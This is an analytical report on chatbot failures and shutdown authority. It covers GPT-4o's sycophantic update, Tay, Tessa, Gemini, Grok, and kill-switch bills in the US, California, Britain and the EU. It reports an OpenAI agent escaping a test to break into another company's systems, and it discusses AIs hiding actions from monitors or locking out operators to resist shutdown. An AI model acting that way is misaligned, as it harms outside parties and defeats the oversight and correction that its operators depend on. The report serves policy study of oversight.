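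OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Results from its general tests of maths, coding, chat performance and personality looked good. Its safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones it wanted. A test for sycophancy was possible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

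The last check before launch was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff chat with the model and judge how it behaves. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. These accounts could both be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review. A specific warning matters because a team told that its model flatters people can write test questions within a day, while a feeling that the model is slightly off is hard to act on.

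OpenAI's managers had to weigh the testers' doubts against good test scores and positive feedback from users in the A/B test. They launched HH, a decision the company later called "the wrong call". The A/B test couldn't show whether the testers were right, because flattery improves ratings. OpenAI needed a different measure, and it could have delayed the launch for a few days to get one. A company can't block every update that makes a tester uneasy, though, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine.

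### Five days in April

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts moving users to HH |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout finishes, and users soon complain about flattery |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI decides to withdraw HH, and late that night staff edit the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | The rollback begins |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users are back on the old version by morning, and paying users follow |

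Users noticed the fault almost immediately. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Staff spent two days watching feedback and early usage, but by then everyone already had the update. If OpenAI had limited the rollout to 5% of users that weekend, the update would have reached at most about 25 million of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

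The system prompt edit was a partial stop, and OpenAI gives no figures for how much it helped. Engineers did the rollback slowly to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. The Decoder (2025) reported that OpenAI moved free users back first.

OpenAI rolled ChatGPT back to a version from late March called GG, which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding.

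The company had also had an earlier warning. In March, Altman and other executives received a wave of emails from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress. Some of the emails may have been about versions even older than GG, which came out late that month.

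The rollback removed the worst version within five days of launch, but a milder form of the fault remained for about three more months, until OpenAI made the less validating GPT-5 the default model in August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT during 2025. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The withdrawn version, HH, was live for less than a week, so it probably explains few of these cases, and the reporting can't show how many people would have had a crisis anyway.

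### What OpenAI explained and changed

In its first account, published in the week of the rollback, OpenAI blamed the fault on too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts. The developer Willison (2025) called this account "relatively thin". He much preferred the second, published on 2 May, and compared it to a good engineering report on an outage.

In the second account, OpenAI suggested that several changes had combined to cause the fault. The company had altered how the model used feedback, memory and recent information, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. This is a reason to test the finished update even when every part has passed its own tests.

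OpenAI also promised several changes to its process:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as hallucination or deception, can block a launch even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results are good.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the launch process.
- Some updates first go to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- The company announces even small updates and lists their known limitations.

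The first promise directly addresses the decision that went wrong. Announcing small updates should also help, because users and staff can then connect a complaint with a recent change. OpenAI expected the changes in HH to be subtle, so apart from a short post by Altman, it had not announced HH in advance or explained much about it.

In its first account, OpenAI also promised users more control over ChatGPT's personality, including a choice of several defaults. This seems a weaker remedy, because trial users had preferred the flattering version and some people would probably choose flattery again.

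OpenAI still had a commercial reason to release a model that people enjoyed. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The testers' power to block a launch will matter most when blocking it would make such a goal harder to meet.

### Tay's 96,000 tweets

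Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within hours, users had goaded it into posting racist and antisemitic messages, including praise for Hitler. Tay tweeted more than 96,000 times before Microsoft suspended the account, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Two days after the launch, the company confirmed that Tay was offline and apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

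A Microsoft spokesperson told eWeek, in *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, that some users had made a coordinated effort to abuse the chatbot. That may well be true, but a company releasing a public chatbot should expect such users. Tay was posting thousands of tweets an hour, too many for staff to read before they appeared. Microsoft needed software that could hold back a reply, or stop the account once offensive replies became common.

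### Three complaints about Tessa

Tessa was a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, promoted by the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA). Psychologists had designed it to choose from a limited set of prewritten replies so that it could not say anything unplanned. In 2022 Cass, the company that ran it, added a generative AI feature that wrote new answers. Cass's founder said NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive said that nobody had told the charity about it and that she would not have approved it.

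Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) describes three complaints. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders charity, sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa encouraged her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with healthy ones. Someone quickly removed the wording. Cass said it came from the prewritten replies, but a psychologist who had led the original team denied that her team wrote it. Early in 2023, Cass dealt with another unsuitable answer, which came from the new AI feature. Cass said NEDA had reported the answer, but NEDA's chief executive did not know which incident Cass meant.

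The third complaint became public on Monday 29 May, when Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, posted on Instagram that Tessa had advised her to lose one to two pounds a week and cut 500 to 1,000 calories a day. NEDA took Tessa down on Tuesday, less than 24 hours after receiving her screenshots.

After each of the first two complaints, someone corrected an answer and left the chatbot running. That is reasonable when every answer is prewritten, because deleting a bad one removes the problem. But a generative model can give the same advice in different words the next day. After the second complaint, Cass should have turned off the new feature and returned to the prewritten replies, which researchers had already tested.

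The timing made a full shutdown more disruptive. NEDA was closing its helpline, and according to Fortune (2023), Tessa was due to replace the staff completely on 1 June, two days after it went offline. NEDA later said that the two decisions were separate and that it had never meant to suggest Tessa could offer the same human connection. NEDA still had a screening tool and a directory of resources, but users could not have a conversation with either. It set no date for Tessa's return.

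### Google's pause on images of people

Google paused one feature of its Gemini chatbot and kept the rest running. At the beginning of February 2024, it gave Gemini the ability to generate images, including images of people. About two and a half weeks later, users began sharing historically inaccurate pictures in which Gemini had varied people's ethnicity where it made no sense. According to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, the pictures went viral that week, and Google paused the generation of images of people on Thursday, 22 February.

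The next day, Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Engineers had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not produce players of only one ethnicity. They had not allowed for requests where showing a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than they intended and refused some harmless requests.

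Both faults were side effects of safeguards. Tests that check only whether a safeguard acts when it should will miss such faults, so engineers also need to test it on requests where it should do nothing. Raghavan promised that Google would improve the feature significantly and test it extensively before turning it back on, but he gave no date.

### Grok's antisemitic replies

xAI's chatbot Grok answers people publicly on the social network X, which made its failure in July 2025 easy to see. It called itself "MechaHitler", repeated antisemitic stereotypes and named Hitler as the person best suited to deal with Jewish people. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11pm Pacific time on Monday 7 July, a change to software around the model accidentally added a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt. Staff noticed the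 bad replies the next morning and began to investigate, but did not disable Grok on X until about 3:13pm, 16 hours after the change.

xAI's engineers tested individual instructions to find the cause. They blamed three, which told Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep the reply engaging. In a thread full of extremist posts, Grok followed these instructions by producing more extremism. The engineers deleted the old instructions and tested Grok on simulations of the threads that had gone wrong. Grok was back on X within days.

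xAI's timeline leaves out earlier signs. The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* cites a report by the news site Gizmodo on Sunday 6 July, the day before the change that xAI blamed. After an update on the Friday, Grok had already told a user that Jewish executives dominated Hollywood and pushed subversive themes. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) connects the failure to a different instruction, added over the weekend, which told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. xAI removed that line on Tuesday. The Monday change may have made a smaller existing fault much worse. If so, xAI had about two days' warning.

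xAI did not credit its own monitoring. On the night of the shutdown, it thanked "the millions of users on X" for helping it identify the problem quickly, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

xAI had promised better controls two months earlier, after Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations and engaged in Holocaust denial. The company blamed an unauthorised edit to the system prompt and said it would prevent anyone from changing the prompt without review. If xAI's July explanation is right, the instructions came through other software, so a reviewer who looked only at edits to the prompt would not have seen them. Knight Capital's losses also began when a change reactivated old, forgotten code. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025), US lawmakers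 asked which checks xAI had added after May and whether its tests before the July update had shown any warning signs.

### Grok's undressed images in 2026

The most serious consumer case of 2026 also involved Grok. Around the end of 2025, users began asking it to undress people in photographs, and it produced sexualised images of women and children. X's safety team first responded on 3 January, after nearly a week of public anger. The team threatened to suspend users who prompted Grok to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM) but announced no changes to Grok, according to *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*.

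The following Friday, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that people could still generate images in the separate Grok app without a subscription. The restriction reduced the number of people who could make images that undress people on X, but it did not itself prevent the model from generating them.

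xAI had a narrower and more effective option. Google had turned off all images of people within days because some of them were embarrassing and wrong. xAI could have done the same, or blocked edits to photographs of real people, while leaving other images available. It took nearly two weeks to impose a weaker limit for a much worse harm, so the delay can't have come from a lack of technical means.

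### Where the time went

In the table, the first warning is the earliest known report of the same kind of fault, whether or not the company believed it. The stop is when the company withdrew or restricted the faulty part for most users.

| Case | First warning from | First harm to warning | Warning to stop | Longer delay | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Unclear, but the tweets were public | Probably minutes or hours | Under two days | Probably after the warning | The chatbot |
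| Tessa, 2022–23 | An outside specialist | Unknown | About seven months | Probably after the warning | The chatbot |
| Gemini, 2024 | Users | Up to two and a half weeks | A few days | Before the warning | Images of people |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | OpenAI's testers, then users | None, as testers warned before launch | Five days from launch | After the warning | The update |
| Grok's replies, 2025 | Users, then the press | Under two days | About two days | After the warning, narrowly | Replies on X |
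| Grok's images, 2026 | Users and the public | Unknown | Nearly two weeks | Probably after the warning | Free image generation on X |

Gemini is the only case in which the delay before the warning was clearly longer than the delay after it. The Grok reply case is close, and either delay could have been the longer one on xAI's timeline, because the company says only that staff noticed the problem in the morning. Tessa's figure depends on treating the October complaint as a warning about the same fault. If Cass is right that the snack advice was prewritten, the first warning about the AI feature came early in 2023, and the delay after it was a few months at most.

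Insiders gave the first known warning only at OpenAI. No automatic alarm is known to have raised the first warning in any of the six cases or in Anthropic's quality faults of 2025.

Companies spent most of the time after a warning deciding whether to believe it. NEDA took Tessa down less than a day after accepting that it was harmful. OpenAI edited its system prompt the same day it decided to withdraw HH. A faster rollback would have saved OpenAI about a day, while acting on its testers' doubts would have prevented the incident. A company needs a rule for how to respond when a credible person reports a fault. For example, it could pause a feature after a second report of the same kind of harm and keep it paused until someone has explained the first.

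### The stops that don't make the news

These six cases are a biased sample because they are all publicised failures. Suppose a company releases 100 faulty updates, and its own alarms catch 95 of them while only 1% of users have the new version. Engineers reverse those 95 within the hour, without any press coverage. The other five reach everyone, and users report the problems. Someone who studied only those five would conclude that the company's alarms never work. The six cases can therefore show how a response goes wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

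The sample also lacks false alarms. OpenAI's testers were right about HH, but to decide how much weight to give such doubts, a company also needs to know how often testers have objected to harmless updates. It can find out by recording every objection and checking later whether it was justified.

A few less dramatic cases do become public. In March 2026 OpenAI indefinitely shelved plans for a sexually explicit chatbot before anyone could use it, amid concern about the risks to society and to the company's reputation, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). In August Grok began sending gibberish to users, mainly on its Grok Lite website. xAI called this a temporary bug and fixed it, according to OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026), which does not mention a shutdown.

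Unnecessary stops are harder to identify, but one may have happened in July 2026 at Who Gives A Crap, a toilet paper company. Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, explains that the company emailed a customer to announce a price of $69.50 for 24 rolls, up from $66 for 48. The "24" was a typo for "48", so the price was rising by only about 5%. When the customer asked about it, the company's AI agent wrongly confirmed that the price would more than double, and the company suspended the agent. Correcting the email and sending questions about prices to a human might have been enough, unless the agent was making other mistakes.

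## Deciding who may order a shutdown

A warning does little good if the person who gives it can't act on it, as OpenAI's testers found with the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. A company can prevent some of these failures by writing down in advance who may stop what. Lawmakers in the US and Europe are also debating whether a government should be able to order a shutdown.

### Pausing unless the alarm is false

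In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the stricter rules that followed. Software monitors the company's models during training and testing, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the software pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

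Under the rule, half an hour of uncertainty is enough reason to stop. Knight Capital's engineers had no guidance on what to do when they were unsure. Paging three teams also means the researchers who want a training run to finish are not the only people judging the alarm. But OpenAI does not say who decides if the teams disagree, or who approves a restart. After the breach, it reviewed its paused research projects one at a time, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in mid-August.

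A chatbot company could adopt the rule for alarms that an engineer can check in half an hour, though the rule does not cover the public version of ChatGPT. In the invented case of the bad update, the duty engineer runs the 500 test questions again. A healthy version, with a true rate of 2%, will almost never score above 4% twice in a row. A faulty version with a true rate of 6% will score 4% or less on the second run only about 3% of the time, so the rerun seldom misses a real fault.

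Subtler alarms may take hours of grading replies to confirm or dismiss. The rule would then reverse nearly every update that set one off, including harmless ones. That's acceptable when 5% of users have the update and the old version still works. It would be a poor rule for closing the whole service, because a company should have positive evidence of serious harm before doing that.

OpenAI told two House Democrats in September that it was building automated shutdowns, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). It eventually wants software to handle severe problems without waiting for a person. Someone would still make the decision months earlier by setting the threshold for a shutdown. Raising that threshold lets a system keep running under conditions that would previously have shut it down, so the change should need the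 same approval as a restart.

### Authority inside the company

The hypothetical company with two million daily users might divide authority like this:

| What stops | Who can order it | Who approves the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in one conversation | Software, or the crisis reviewer on duty | A crisis reviewer |
| An update that some users have | The duty engineer, or software at a higher threshold | The head of safety and an engineer who did not build the update |
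| A feature, for everyone | The duty engineer or the safety manager on call | The head of safety |
| The whole service | The executive on call, or two senior staff if the executive does not answer within ten minutes | The chief executive and the head of safety together |

An executive must approve shutting down the service, but a dangerous chatbot should not stay running just because no executive can be reached. The company keeps both an engineer and a safety manager on call, because an engineer who is good at comparing two versions of a model may not know whether its advice about a medicine is dangerous.

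Business customers need a similar arrangement. OpenAI pauses or ends some chats as a precaution, and the owner of an eligible company workspace can arrange to receive automatic safety alerts. An ordinary administrator can't, according to an OpenAI help page. If the workspace owner has left the company, the alerts may reach nobody.

Commercial pressure is harder to deal with. Anyone responsible for a growth target, such as OpenAI's 2025 goal of 5% more daily users, will find it hard to judge a stop fairly, so product managers are not in the table. They can tell the duty engineer how many people a stop would affect, but they can't delay it. The head of safety's pay should not depend on growth. If the chief executive overrules a stop or insists on a restart, the reason should go to the board in writing.

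Staff also need protection after an honest mistake. An unnecessary shutdown is obvious by the next morning, but the company may never trace a user's harm to an alarm that an engineer dismissed. An engineer who expects blame only for shutting the chatbot down will wait too long. The company can correct for this by reviewing a sample of dismissed alarms as carefully as it reviews unnecessary shutdowns.

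All of this works only while the chief executive respects it, since a chief executive can usually replace the head of safety.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Two members of the US House of Representatives, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. In the draft that Lieu published, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a company that meets three conditions:

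- It runs an AI system whose development took more than $100 million of computing power, at market prices for cloud computing, or it runs a product that contains such a system.
- It offers the system to others through a hosted service or a programming interface.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, would update these definitions every year. A covered company would need the technical ability to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, and shut the system down. It would also need to be able to suspend any account or pattern of use that the company or the department considered a risk. It would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it.

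The department would also have to consider requiring gentler measures that match the severity of the risk, including slowing the model, turning off one of its capabilities, suspending it, and moving users to a backup or an earlier version. Rep. Ted Lieu's office, in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), describes the bill as establishing a graduated response. But the text only requires the department to consider such a framework, so the department could decide against it. A company might then comply with the law if it could suspend accounts or patterns of use and shut down the whole model, even if it could not turn off one feature or return to an earlier version.

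The secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could determine that a covered incident had occurred and order the company to take proportionate action. The company would have to act as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and monitoring data, and tell users how the order affected them. The department would then check compliance, inspecting the company's premises if necessary, and report to Congress.

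A company that objected would have 48 hours to petition the secretary, but the petition would not suspend the order. The secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal, so a chatbot could be offline for a week before the company had an answer. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no expiry date for the order, so even a justified order could remain in force long after engineers had repaired the fault.

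The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that barely met the revenue threshold would take in about $1.4 million a day, so the larger fine would soon ruin it. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to close. The department could also ask the attorney general to take such a company to court.

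### Would harm to chatbot users count?

The bill defines four kinds of covered incident, all of which must happen outside structured testing:

1. Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
3. The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitor or a shutdown mechanism.
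4. The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second kind requires anyone to be harmed. A model that hid one harmless action from its monitor would qualify, but a single user's death would not, because the threshold is ten. Several deaths might be counted together if the same fault caused them all, but the department would have to show this. It would struggle to do so for the three deaths among ChatGPT users that Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported.

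One death might still count as a loss of control. The bill's examples include a system that disobeys its developer in critical infrastructure "or another high-stakes context", and a conversation about suicide is surely high-stakes. If a company told its chatbot to direct people towards help and the chatbot instead encouraged a suicide plan, the department could call that an incident even if the user survived. The company would reply that its model made a terrible mistake but was not pursuing a goal of its own.

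The flattering update to GPT-4o is more ambiguous. OpenAI's published rules discouraged flattery, so in one sense the model was pursuing a goal that the company did not intend. But OpenAI had trained it on users' approval, so the company arguably did intend the goal and misjudged the result. A secretary could therefore use this definition to argue for taking a popular chatbot offline for flattery or for ignoring a series of suicides.

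| Event | Covered incident? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot hides an action from its monitor and nobody is hurt | Yes | Concealment needs no harm |
| One fault causes ten deaths | Yes, if the department can prove the cause | It meets the threshold |
| One user dies | Uncertain | It counts only as a possible loss of control |
| An update flatters millions of people | Uncertain | OpenAI may or may not have intended the goal |
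| Grok undresses people in photographs | Probably not | Grok did what its users asked |

The poor fit is not surprising, since Lieu presents the bill as a way to prevent "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill's exemption for personal use could make the fit worse. A company is exempt if it provides a system "for personal, academic, or non-commercial utilization only". ChatGPT would not qualify, because OpenAI also sells its models to businesses. But a companion app with $600 million in revenue might qualify, since its customers may all be private individuals who use it for personal reasons, and the word "or" suggests that personal use doesn't also have to be non-commercial.

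The sponsors probably meant to protect hobbyists and researchers. But hobbyists do not earn $500 million from a model, so on that reading the exemption would do almost nothing, and courts are reluctant to treat part of a law as pointless. The department could not fix the problem in its yearly update, because the exemption overrides its power to change the definitions. Congress could fix it by limiting the exemption to free services.

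The revenue threshold would exempt smaller companion apps. The department could still order their supplier to withdraw the model, but that would stop every other product built on it. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the bill as written would not affect open-weight models either.

### Rival bills in Congress

The bill was still in committee at the end of November. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, although its sponsors could introduce it again.

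Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would leave the decision to companies. His AI Emergency Button Act, apparently S. 5417, would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the US. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, but Kennedy rejected the idea, saying it would cause further delay.

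The day before Senator John Kennedy's AI kill switch bill failed, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators did not expect any of three AI bills to move. Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, called the bill the latest of several failed attempts to advance AI legislation. On 24 September, Representative Thomas Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill with the same name as Kennedy's, according to Targeted News Service.

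Kennedy's approach would at least ensure that companies have a switch, which Knight Capital lacked, but it would do nothing about a company that declines to use it. Paul's objection is a good one against a mandate that covers all kinds of software. It is much weaker against Lieu and Moran's thresholds, because few medical software firms would meet them. However, a doctor's software would still fail if it relied on a model that the government had shut down.

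### California's vetoed shutdown clause

California almost required a kill switch in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have applied to models that took more than $100 million and more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer would also have had to write down when it would use the switch and consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The decision to shut down would have stayed with the developer, though the attorney general could have sued over violations.

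Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that a law based on a model's cost and size could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He was probably right about companion chatbots, because the harm depends more on how a company designs its characters and which users it lets talk to them than on what the model cost to train. The same criticism applies to Lieu and Moran's bill.

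On 18 September 2026 Newsom signed an executive order to advance the creation of an AI kill switch. Feldgoise and colleagues list it among recent proposals to require one, but for now the order leads only to a study and doesn't require any company to build anything. SB 243 and the failed AB 1988 deal with users in crisis, so California still has no general rule on when a company must withdraw a faulty chatbot.

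### Britain and the European Union

The British government rejected a proposed kill-switch amendment in September 2026. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports the decision and the objection that a British switch would not protect the country from superintelligence built in the US. That may be true of a future system that can act across borders by itself, but it's a weak objection to a switch for chatbots, because a company can withdraw a chatbot from British users wherever its servers are.

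The EU's AI Act requires a "stop" button, or something similar that brings the system to a safe halt, only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess benefit claims. The people overseeing such a system must be able to use it. The requirement was originally due to apply to most of these systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The delay makes little difference to an ordinary chatbot, which is not high-risk under the Act, but a company that sold the same chatbot for screening job applicants would have to provide the button.

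The Commission has a separate power over the general-purpose models on which most chatbots run. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model in the EU. The Next Web points out that the Commission's AI Office publishes nothing on the subject, so nobody outside the Commission knows whether it has done so. The power applies to the model's provider, so it may not help when the fault is in the system prompt or memory feature of another company's app. The Commission can also demand safeguards when a model poses a serious "systemic risk", but this means large-scale effects on matters such as public health, and a chatbot that flattered its users for a week might not qualify.

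National regulators can order companies to withdraw dangerous AI systems that break the Act. But the Act requires little of companies offering ordinary chatbots, beyond telling people they are talking to a machine and not manipulating them in ways likely to cause significant harm. To order the withdrawal of a chatbot that had merely become too agreeable, a regulator would probably have to prove that it broke the ban on manipulation, which would be difficult.

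### Should a government hold the switch?

The main argument for letting the government order a shutdown is that a company may act too late, because users and their families bear most of the harm from a delay. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, adds that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network expects a shutdown requirement to help the industry, because customers will trust a developer that can stop its own systems. Both groups support the House bill.

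Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86% of voters favoured requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability, but that figure doesn't show how many people want the government to control it.

Governments may act even without a dedicated law. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to shut down two of Anthropic's models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's argument in Lawfare that the US has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent standard for using it. A law that defined the incidents that justify a shutdown, allowed appeals and required reports to Congress could restrain officials as well as empower them. Lieu and Moran's bill would only partly do this, because it leaves the export controls in place, so officials could still choose whichever route had fewer conditions.

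Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen oppose the bill in *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (University of Florida, 2026), arguing that "good science fiction makes for bad policy". They imagine an AI that changes the passwords on its own servers, locks out the people trying to stop it, and then attacks air traffic control. A government shutdown order would be little use because the company could not obey it. This objection is much weaker for consumer chatbots, which the companies running them can normally shut down.

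Lisa Klaassen and Frazier, writing about catastrophic risks, consider it dangerously unclear who orders a shutdown, what it shuts off, and when it is justified. For consumer chatbots, all three questions have workable answers, but they differ from those in the House bill.

An order seems justified when a serious harm is continuing and the company has known about it for long enough to act. The House bill's emergency orders require an incident that has already happened, although Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation describes the bill as letting the government intervene when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". This requirement is less of a drawback for chatbots, because the harm usually builds up over many conversations. A regulator could have given xAI 48 hours to stop Grok from undressing people in photographs, instead of watching for nearly two weeks. Grok's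 images were public, but regulators would often lack evidence of less visible faults because the company holds the logs and test scores. The law could require companies to report serious alarms about such faults.

Feldgoise and colleagues note that different kinds of incident need different kill switches, but an official will rarely know whether a bad reply came from the model, the prompt or the memory. A shutdown order could therefore name the harm and a deadline, and let the company choose what to shut off. A reluctant company might choose a measure that doesn't work, as xAI did when it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. To prevent this, the order could include a test, such as checking that Grok refuses a set of requests to undress people, both on X and in its own app. If the company failed the test, the regulator could order it to turn off the whole feature.

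The Department of Homeland Security is a reasonable choice to deal with an AI that attacks computer networks, but it has no particular expertise in suicide or emotional dependence. A consumer protection or health regulator would be better placed to judge a chatbot. It could restrict a single feature without a judge's approval, because users would still have a working product. A full shutdown should require a judge's approval beforehand or, if there isn't time, within about three days. The order should lapse after two weeks unless the judge renews it. Requiring approval first would sometimes delay an emergency shutdown by hours, which is a reason to let the regulator act first when lives are at immediate risk.

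A company might still refuse a shutdown order. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut off its electricity quickly. Data centres also have backup power, which kept some of them running in two recent events when they lost their connection to the grid. Colgan and colleagues see the courts as the realistic route, and criticise current proposals for concentrating on who decides and neglecting how to carry out the decision. For a consumer chatbot, a court could also order app stores to remove the app and payment firms to stop processing subscriptions, although people who had already installed the app could keep using it until the company gave in.

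## When stopping the service causes harm

Whoever orders a shutdown also has to consider the harm it causes. Some people treat a chatbot as a friend or partner, and losing it can distress them badly even when the company had good reason to shut it down. Researchers have measured this distress in surveys and online posts, but they have not shown how often it leads to illness, hospital treatment or suicide attempts.

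### Replika's change without warning

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could reach sexual content. The company had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its global revenue. It tightened its age checks and, without telling users, removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, worldwide. Companions that used to engage in it now replied "let's change the subject". Moderators of Replika forums on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March the company let people who had signed up before February restore their old companions.

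*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies of how users experience such a loss. Mourning is scored from 0 to 100.

| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of closeness | 101 Replika users | They felt closer to Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a close relative |
| Imagined loss | 120 Replika users | Expected mourning was 64 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand |
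| Reddit posts before and after the change | 12,793 posts by 3,784 people | Negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141 |
| Imagined update that makes the companion cold | 320 users of companion apps | Mourning was 51, or 39 if users could go back to the old version |
| Imagined improvement | 302 users of companion apps | Mourning was 14 with no change, 21 if the companion understood language better, and 40 if it could love hundreds of users at once |

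Only the third study measured reactions to a real event. Negative posts stayed unusually common for nearly a month. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. When the researchers read 100 posts related to serious mental health effects, 34 explicitly described a struggle and 24 linked it to losing Replika. Posts mentioning a refund rose from 3 to 321, so much of the anger came from customers who had lost something they paid for. People who post about an app are also likely to be its most attached users.

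The fifth study matters for anyone choosing a fallback, because it suggests that even a more capable model can feel like a loss.

Replika also removed the feature for more people than it had to. The Italian order concerned Italians' data and the reports concerned children, but adults in every country lost the feature. Removing it only in Italy, or only from accounts without a confirmed age, would have hurt fewer people.

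### Thirty disruptions compared

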